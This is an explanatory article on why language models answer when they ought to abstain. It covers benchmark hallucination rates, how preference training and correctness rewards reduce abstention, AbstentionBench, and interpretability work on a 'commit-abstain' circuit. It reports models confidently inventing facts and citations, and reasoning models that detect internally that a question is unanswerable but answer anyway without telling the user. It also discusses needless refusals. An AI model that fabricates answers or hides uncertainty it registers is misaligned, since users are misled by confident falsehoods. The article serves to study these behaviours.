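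The same calculation is possible for several later models. Version 1.1 replaced many of the questions in October 2026, so its results aren't comparable with earlier ones:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | v1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 43 | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | v1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 43 | 72.6% |
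| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 57% |

The two middle rows show how much the comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 depends on the penalty for errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 set a record for accuracy but also hallucinated more than Fable 5, and that the two effects cancelled out. Correct answers and errors both rose by 1.8 points, so Fable 5.1 is better on accuracy and tied on the net score. With three points off per error, it would score lower, at about −4 compared with −1 for Fable 5.

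Fable 5.2's rate of about 57% is estimated from rounded figures, and the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. As of December 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates on v1.1, at 4% each. At most about 4% of their responses can be wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share, but they also give fewer correct answers. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model can have scored above 64. Since the Gemini models make so few errors, a net score of 64 or less means their accuracy is at most about two-thirds, compared with 79% for Fable 5.2.

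Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini is more reliable depends on how much harm an error does. The benchmark subtracts one point per error, and Fable 5.2 scores higher. If it subtracted nine, Fable 5.2 would score roughly −30, and a user for whom errors are that harmful might prefer Gemini. A low hallucination rate alone is not a strong reason to choose a model, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%.

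OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the first version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy also rose by 4 points, so the drop didn't come merely from withholding answers that would have been right.

OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which was changed to 2% within about three hours. Rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can both be correct, because "hallucination rate" has no standard definition. A rate that counts wrong answers among all answers will be much lower than one that excludes correct answers from the total, and easier questions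 lower it further.

AA-Omniscience also counts towards a general ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which weakens the complaint that only specialist tests penalise errors. Version 5.0.1 of the index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. The model from the 100-question example would earn 11 index points by abstaining (6 for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating) and only 6.8 by guessing. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, guessing would gain it 0.8 points. A developer trying to climb this ranking therefore has a reason to teach a model to abstain. But the other tests in such an index can easily outweigh that reason. GPT-5.5 led an earlier version in April 2026 despite its hallucination rate of 86%.

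## How later training and product decisions reduce abstention

Post-training changes a model directly, whereas benchmark scores affect it only through the developers who act on them. Some post-training rewards replies that people prefer, and some rewards answers that pass an automated check. Either kind can teach a model to answer when it should abstain. Companies then build the model into a product whose instructions and layout may also favor answering over abstaining.

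### Preference training

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each reply a score, R, and its training minimises

−log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

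where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person would prefer the first reply, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. People don't need to read these new replies, so a bias in the reward model can shape the chatbot without anyone noticing.

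The scores predict which reply people will prefer, which can differ from which reply is true. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early account of the method from Anthropic, reports that reward models trained on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, but only in the sense that they accurately predicted how often people would prefer a reply. Someone who doesn't look up the answer may well prefer "15 June" to "I don't know", and an accurate reward model will learn to score the date higher.

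*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models favour confidence for its own sake. The researchers added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher number, even when people had rejected the reply. The researchers also asked language models to rate their confidence in their answers to common-sense questions. Before preference training, the ratings were spread across the scale, but afterwards most were near the top.

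This is good evidence of a bias in reward models, but weaker evidence of one in the people whose choices train them. Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably learned the bias from something else, such as a general association between confident wording and good replies.

### Calibration before and after

The classic evidence that post-training worsens calibration is a pair of charts OpenAI published in 2023, showing GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning. The charts cover only one model and multiple-choice questions.

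Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the comparison to open questions. They asked a model the same question many times, grouped the replies by meaning, and took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 70% of the replies meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. Across models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), the pretrained versions were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The versions trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in any format.

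Further training can repair the damage to calibration, at least in small tests. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) examined a model trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was about 20 percentage points, and further training aimed at calibration cut this to about 2.

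No such before-and-after comparison is available for current commercial models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the technical reports for any of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outsiders can measure only the finished product, which mixes the effects of every stage of training.

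Those measurements come from very different studies. Moore's study covered eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) included a chart-reading quiz with 102 scored answers per model. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict whether it could settle open problems in geometry, then let it try.

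| Study | Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | Six sets of questions | Average of eleven models | 88% | 79% |
| Sánchez | Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Sánchez | Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Sánchez | Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | 87 open mathematical problems | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

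The gap in the last row is partly an effect of the design. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it thought it had at least an even chance of solving, so the selection favoured problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its estimates were still informative, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 5 of the other 70. The campaign, in which separate copies of the model checked each proposed solution, ended with 75 of the original 100 problems listed as open rather than solved.

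ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. So post-training doesn't have to leave a chatbot with useless confidence estimates, though it often leaves them too high.

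### Rewards for right answers

Reasoning models go through another kind of training, in which a program grades many attempts at the same mathematics or programming problem, marking each one correct or incorrect.

Suppose a model attempts a hard problem ten times, abstaining six times and guessing four times, and one guess is right. The correct guess gets a reward of 1 and every other attempt gets 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's average reward (0.1) from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.3). The correct guess ends up with +3 and becomes more likely. Each of the other nine attempts, including the six abstentions, ends up with about −0.33 and becomes less likely. Abstentions and wrong guesses are penalized equally, but only a guess can earn the reward. If the model trains on thousands of problems that all have answers,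 it gets no chance to learn that "I don't know" can be the right response.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured this effect in four small models trained on about 40,000 competition problems. The models were tested on unanswerable questions, many of them mathematics problems with a key fact removed. The training could cut the abstention rate by more than 80%. Afterwards, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on at most 1% of the questions in each of three test sets, even though every training question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

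They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same Llama model now abstained on 70% to 79% of the unanswerable questions. The training algorithm was the same, so the earlier loss of abstention came from what it rewarded. The change usually lowered accuracy on ordinary problems by a few points. It also barely helped the smallest model, which abstained on only 1% to 4% of the unanswerable mathematics problems.

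### AbstentionBench

The broadest test of this behaviour is *AbstentionBench*, from researchers at Meta. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, and sorts them into six kinds. The examples here are illustrations, not items from the test:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | What were Cleopatra's last words? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
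| Possibly out of date | Who won yesterday's election? |
| Subjective | Is it wrong to eat meat? |
| Missing facts | A train travels for two hours. How far does it go? |
| Unclear intent | When did *Casino Royale* come out? |

The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A language model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

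To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics, where they often invented the missing fact and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

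The 24% figure is only indirect evidence about right-or-wrong rewards, because both models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of other models. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved when the model learned from example replies and again when it learned from preferences, then fell when it trained on right-or-wrong rewards. On questions with missing facts, however, abstention dropped sharply after the first stage.

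The Tülu result complicates the case against preference training. The same kind of training that makes stated confidence too high can also make a model say "I don't know" more often, perhaps because people prefer an honest reply when a question obviously has no answer. A made-up answer to an ordinary factual question, such as someone's birthday, is harder for them to spot.

### Later tests of reasoning models

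Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main finding on newer models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They compared the reasoning and chat versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. The check is only partly independent because about half of the questions came from *AbstentionBench*.

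The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than 83 human participants. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, who chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to volunteer an abstention, though their prompt warned that information might be missing. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to tell the user.

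Asking an existing model to reason doesn't help much either. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models with questions about a robot's surroundings. Prompting them to think before answering improved abstention slightly in the smallest models and worsened it in larger ones.

Other results suggest the opposite. In LifeEval, a test in Moore's study, models guess a person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess is within a certain number of years. Reasoning models' estimates averaged 54%, and their guesses would have been right 54% of the time according to US life tables. Chat models' estimates averaged 67%, but their guesses would have been right 53% of the time. Many of the chat models were older or smaller, which could explain part of the difference, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a similar effect within a single model. GPT-5 had a Brier score of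 0.141 at low reasoning effort and about 0.12 at the standard and high settings.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different behaviour. LifeEval and *ConfidenceBench* require models to state a probability, which reasoning can help them work out. *AbstentionBench* measures whether a model abstains without being asked how sure it is. A reasoning model may therefore estimate its uncertainty fairly well when asked, but still give a doubtful answer without a warning.

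The controlled comparisons also involve fairly small open models, and developers of larger ones may have corrected the problem. Judging by its AA-Omniscience results, GPT-6 Astra is far more likely to abstain than its predecessor, so reasoning ability and abstention can improve together.

### Instructions, layout and company policy

Chatbot products usually add a system prompt before the user's question. This is a set of instructions from the company that runs the product, and it can change how often the model abstains. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention in both chat and reasoning models. Conversely, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told that only correct answers would count. An instruction to be as helpful as possible could have a similar effect if the model interprets "helpful" as "gives an answer".

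Page layout may also reduce abstention. A traditional search engine can respond to an obscure question with a list of links and make no claim of its own. When a search page reserves a space at the top for an AI-written answer, that space has to be filled, like the compulsory field in Usman's form. The operator can avoid this by leaving out the AI answer when the evidence is poor.

AI companies also want fewer needless refusals. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), they updated their chatbots between 2024 and 2025 to decline fewer prompts, which made the chatbots more useful for some questions but more likely to spread falsehoods.

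Published guidelines try to balance these aims. OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong one, which favours abstention when a model is unsure. But its rulebook for models, the *Model Spec* (2025), also includes defaults that users or developers can override, so the company that builds a product has some say in how its chatbot behaves. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". It adds that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that being overly cautious is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest. The constitution's honesty requirements also include calibration, as quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

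None of this instructs a model to guess, and the warning about caution applies most naturally to refusals. But refusals and abstentions overlap inside the model, so training against needless refusals might also reduce useful abstentions. How often this happens in commercial models is unknown.

### When caution costs too much

OpenAI notes that post-training also reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Going back to the pretrained model would restore some calibration but bring back these errors.

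More abstention isn't always better, either. In the earlier 100-question example, the model that guesses gets 68 right and 32 wrong. Suppose training makes it so cautious that it abstains on the 40 questions it had been guessing on and on 20 of the other 60. It then makes no errors but gives only 40 correct answers. Users lose 28 correct answers to avoid 32 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least seven-eighths as much harm as a right one does good. The model that guesses may be more useful to someone who wants ideas for a quiz night, but the cautious one is better for someone checking a drug dose.

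The models in Moore's study were mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions, so a chatbot that abstained below a fixed level of stated confidence would withhold some correct answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a chatbot that hedged everything would be no better, because users couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

How much abstaining inconveniences the user also depends on what the chatbot does instead of answering. *AbstentionBench* gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. Replying "I can't answer that" doesn't help the owner, but asking for the dog's weight requires only one more message from them.

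## How a model settles between answering and abstaining

Some reasoning models detect early that a question lacks necessary information, then answer it anyway. To find out how this happens, researchers examine the computation that precedes the first word of the reply. A language model passes text through layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons called an MLP, which processes the information at each token. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running internal state called the residual stream, and the model calculates its scores for the next token from the final state.

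### Familiar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of the model out of "features", which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. They used the approximation to infer which features had led to a reply, then tested these inferences by strengthening or suppressing those features in the real model.

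Without the chat format, the model continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so in a chat this model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates them further. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

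This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the facts are missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. Recognising the name probably switched off the default response, and the model then probably produced the most plausible title it could. This kind of hallucination can therefore occur even when post-training has made declining the default.

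The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

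### Entity recognition in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism in open models, using many more names. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, whatever the type of name. For example, one feature responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and another to *20 Angry Men*, which doesn't exist.

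These features also influenced what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed that feature's influence, it declined far fewer than usual. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, but changing them altered how often the chat version declined to answer. Post-training therefore seems to have connected abstention to a familiarity signal that already existed. That signal also affects recall. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made certain attention heads, which normally retrieve facts about a name, attend less to that name, even when it was known.

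### The commit-abstain margin

Familiar names can't explain why a model answers a question that a supplied passage leaves open. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied such cases by comparing the model's scores for possible first words of the reply. They identified 17 words that typically begin an abstention, including "Sorry", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). Every other word, or strictly every other token, counts as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

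Δ = (highest score of any answering first word) − (highest score of any abstaining first word)

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. Suppose "Yes" is the top answering word with a score of 14, and "I" is the top abstaining word with a score of 12. The margin Δ is +2, which makes "Yes" about 7.4 times as probable as "I", because the ratio of the two probabilities is e^Δ.

The first word is a good predictor of whether the model will answer or abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that started with an answer and then switched to abstaining.

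Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows, such as future events. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Those in MuSiQue require several facts from supplied documents, one of which the designers have removed.

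The AUROC measures how well the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean was 0.811, and all 30 combinations of model and benchmark were above chance, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. The models' internal states therefore contained information about whether a question had an answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

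The models made the opposite error just as often. By the same measure, they leaned towards abstaining on about 29% of the answerable questions. On MuSiQue, they leaned towards abstaining on 42% of the answerable questions and towards answering on only 10% of the unanswerable ones. These models separate the two kinds of question imperfectly, but the results don't show a general bias towards answering.

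### Finding the components that matter

Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin can be split into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs:

Δ = constant + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

where each v is one component's contribution, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining. Many components contribute something, so Nguyen and colleagues needed a way to find the ones that matter for telling the two kinds of question apart.

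The researchers gave each component a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) that multiplies its output. They kept the model fixed while an algorithm adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the adjustment in two separate runs. In one, an added pressure pushed every gate open, and they labeled the components whose gates stayed shut "abstention-promoting". In the other, the pressure pushed every gate shut, and they labeled the components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting". They treated components that followed the pressure in both runs as irrelevant. They repeated this from ten random starting points and kept only components that had the same role in at least eight.

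The remaining components, which the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit, made up a median of 5.2% of all components, ranging from 2.0% to 11.8%. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit has 53 of about 700. The share is small partly because only 72 to 87 preselected candidates per model went through the gating. But when the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the candidates in three of the models, they found at most two more components of either kind. The circuit's contributions alone gave the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases.

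### Early build-up and late correction

The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. By 70% of the way through the layers, about 2.5 commitment-promoting components had appeared, on average, for each abstention-promoting one. This ratio varied from 1.2 in one Gemma model to 7.3 in one Llama model, and the two counts were nearly equal by the last layers. For unanswerable questions, the running total also rises towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whatever the model eventually does. The total then drops sharply if the model is going to abstain, but if the model is going to answer, it keeps rising until about 90% and the later drop is too small to reverse the rise.

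Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model's correction often comes too late and is too weak. To test this, they multiplied the outputs of the components that promote abstaining or answering. Tripling the outputs that promote abstaining cut the share of unanswerable questions the model answered from 30% to 20%. Tripling those that promote answering cut the share of answerable questions on which it abstained from 32% to 21%. With much larger multipliers, the model almost never abstained on answerable questions, but the share of unanswerable questions it answered rose back to about 27%. The researchers take this as evidence that the push to answer is intrinsically stronger than the push to abstain.

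That last comparison may be unfair. Multiplying a component by 100 could disrupt the model so much that it produces nonsense, which would be counted as an answer because every first word outside the list of 17 is.

Removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. If these components mainly pushed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more. The labels partly explain this result. They depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes the model towards answering or abstaining. A component that favours answering every question is still labelled "abstention-promoting" if it does so more strongly on the unanswerable ones.

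The evidence is stronger that these components help the model distinguish the two kinds of question. Removing those that promote commitment lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.07. The running totals fit an early push and a weak late correction, but the removal experiment doesn't clearly support that pattern.

### A classifier that reads the circuit

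Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question is answerable. The model abstains if the predicted probability is too low. On questions held out from training, this raised the accuracy of the decision to 81.4%, from 69.2% when using the sign of the margin. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions.

The accuracy here is that of the choice between answering and abstaining, not of the answers themselves. The published accuracy and recall figures also make it possible to calculate how often the model still answered unanswerable questions:

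| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Unanswerable questions answered: classifier | Answerable questions declined: margin | Answerable questions declined: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

Most of the headline 12.2-point gain comes from fewer needless abstentions rather than less hallucination. The classifier greatly reduced unsupported answers on KUQ, but hardly changed them on SQuAD 2.0 and more than doubled them on MuSiQue. It could still be useful, because a different cut-off for abstaining would trade one kind of error for the other.

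The classifier kept an advantage on two benchmarks it hadn't been trained on and, after retraining, on two larger models with 27 and 35 billion parameters. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full internal states, achieved most of this gain without reading the circuit, with an average accuracy of about 79% on the main benchmarks.

The paper's rate of unsupported answers can't be read as a rate of hallucination, because it counts some replies that may be correct as failures to abstain. In one of the paper's two worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model agrees that data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. KUQ classes the question as an unsolved research problem, but the answer isn't obviously false. In the other, a passage about a Scottish election states that many of Labour's key figures lost their seats, and the question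 asks whose key figures returned. The Ministral model replies that Labour's did not return, which agrees with the passage and arguably corrects the question.

The tests also cover a narrow range of cases. The models are small by current standards, and two of the three main benchmarks test reading comprehension. The study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a made-up birthday. The first word is less informative when a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

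### A failure of control or of knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. On this view, the model has information indicating that it should abstain but answers anyway. This is plausible for the questions they used, since the margin and the circuit both contain such information.

A simpler kind of control failure is a badly placed cut-off. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "YES" every time, although half were invalid. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89. This difference was usually larger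 for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it always fell on the "YES" side of the cut-off. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did showing the model four worked examples.

This task had no option to abstain, so the result can't be transferred directly, but it suggests an easy check on the commit-abstain results. On MuSiQue, the models abstained far too often and rarely answered wrongly, so the cut-off looks misplaced. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the cut-off for the margin as well as for the classifier. The unadjusted cut-off could explain part of the classifier's gain in accuracy, but not all of it, because the classifier also ranked the questions better, with an average AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.782 for the margin on the same held-out questions.

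Recognizing that a question has no answer is also different from recognizing that one doesn't know the answer. Nobody can answer a KUQ question about the future, and any careful reader can see that a passage omits a fact. A model's internal signal for such cases may reflect the question rather than the limits of the model's knowledge. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, found that on standard tests, a model's internal states were no better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a model's internal states early in its reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would get right, once question difficulty was taken into account.

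In tests reported in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B's internal state carried a usable signal of whether it would abstain, but almost none of whether its answer would be wrong. Kazei asked the model 784 factual questions, including 153 about obscure facts that were probably in its training data. It got about two-thirds of the obscure ones wrong but declined none of them. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model's internal state before the first word of its response predicted whether it would abstain or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points better than the text of the question did. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the advantage was only 2.4 points, which is within the noise.

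Kazei could also change the model's internal state so that almost every reply began like an abstention, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the opening words had the same effect. These results are consistent with the 97.6% agreement that Nguyen and colleagues measured, because a first word that the model produces on its own can predict the reply without controlling it. But a remedy that changes only the first word may achieve less than their figures suggest.

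Some models contain better information about their own errors. In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B had a much stronger signal of correctness than the Qwen model, and the signal largely carried over between sets of questions. Llama 3's post-training taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, which may be why. In a small Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found an "unknown" feature that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, even after they excluded the questions the model declined. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) also found internal information about whether answers were true, but a detector trained on one kind of task didn't necessarily work on another.

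The strongest evidence against a pure control failure concerns familiar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted two open models' wrong answers by how much each depended on what the model had learned about the subject. The wrong answer "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" depends heavily on that learning, because Obama and Chicago often appear together in the training text, while an invented birthplace for an obscure person depends on it much less.

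To measure this, they blocked the attention from the subject's name and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. In LLaMA-3-8B, existing methods were good at detecting errors that depended little on the subject, with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93. For errors like the one about Obama, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69, because the model's internal states closely resembled those behind correct answers. After being trained to decline, the model declined 82% of the questions behind the easily detected errors, but only 33% of those behind the others.

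Errors like the one about Obama made up about 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's wrong answers overall, but about 29% of those about the most popular subjects. Better control over when the model abstains could prevent many invented answers about obscure people, since the model's internal states usually distinguish these from real recall. It would do much less to prevent false associations with famous people, because the internal states give little sign of those errors.

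## How a guess comes to read like a fact

A model's internal state often carries some sign that an answer is uncertain, but little of this reaches the user. Suppose someone asks a chatbot when an obscure composer was born. The model gives 14 March 1874 a probability of 12%, three other dates 10%, 9% and 8%, and another 61 dates 1% each. The chatbot replies, "The composer was born on 14 March 1874." If the model is well calibrated, answers with this probability are wrong 88% of the time, but the chatbot would write the same sentence if the probability were 99%.

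### One date out of many

Some of the doubt disappears when the software picks a date, because it adds the date to the text without its 12% probability or the list of alternatives. The model's stored internal states may keep a trace of the uncertainty, so it could still add "but I'm not certain" afterwards, though nothing in the procedure makes it do so.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each option as often as its probability suggests, so 14 March would appear in 12% of replies. At other temperatures, T, it first changes each probability p to

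p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

If we treat the whole date as a single choice, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of replies that give 14 March from 12% to 32%. At a temperature close to zero, nearly every reply gives that date. This consistency doesn't make the date more likely to be right.

The guess can also spread to later answers. If the user then asks how old the composer was at a premiere in June 1900, the chatbot can calculate 26 from its own earlier reply. The arithmetic is correct, and the second answer looks like independent support for the first.

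### The style of reference text

A chatbot's confident wording comes from the text it was trained on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that models trained on authoritative internet text rarely express doubt unprompted. The writer of an encyclopedia entry normally looks up a birthday before stating it, and leaves it out if the search fails. That check justifies the flat tone of "was born on", which a model learns from the finished entry without doing the check itself.

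Reference works sometimes include hedges, such as "born around 1874", but these reflect what historians don't know, which is a poor guide to what a model hasn't learned. A model could learn to write "around" for medieval monks and exact dates for modern composers without having learned when a particular composer was born.

Word order makes the problem worse. The model writes "The composer was born on" before it reaches the uncertain part, and each of those words is easy to predict. By then, almost the only natural way to continue is with a date. The opening works much like the compulsory field in Usman's form, except that the model wrote it itself.

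Training a model on examples of hedged answers is hard. Yona and colleagues note that the examples are fixed, while the right amount of doubt depends on what the model has learned at the time. Examples that say "I'm not sure" about facts the model has learned train it to express false doubt, while flat statements of facts it hasn't learned train false confidence.

### Exact details and invented citations

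The model could have given a less exact answer. If the dates in the 1870s have a combined probability of 85%, "Probably in the 1870s" would be more useful than a wrong date or "I don't know". But biographies usually give a day, month and year, so the most likely text contains all three. The added detail makes the answer more convincing, even though it is less likely to be true.

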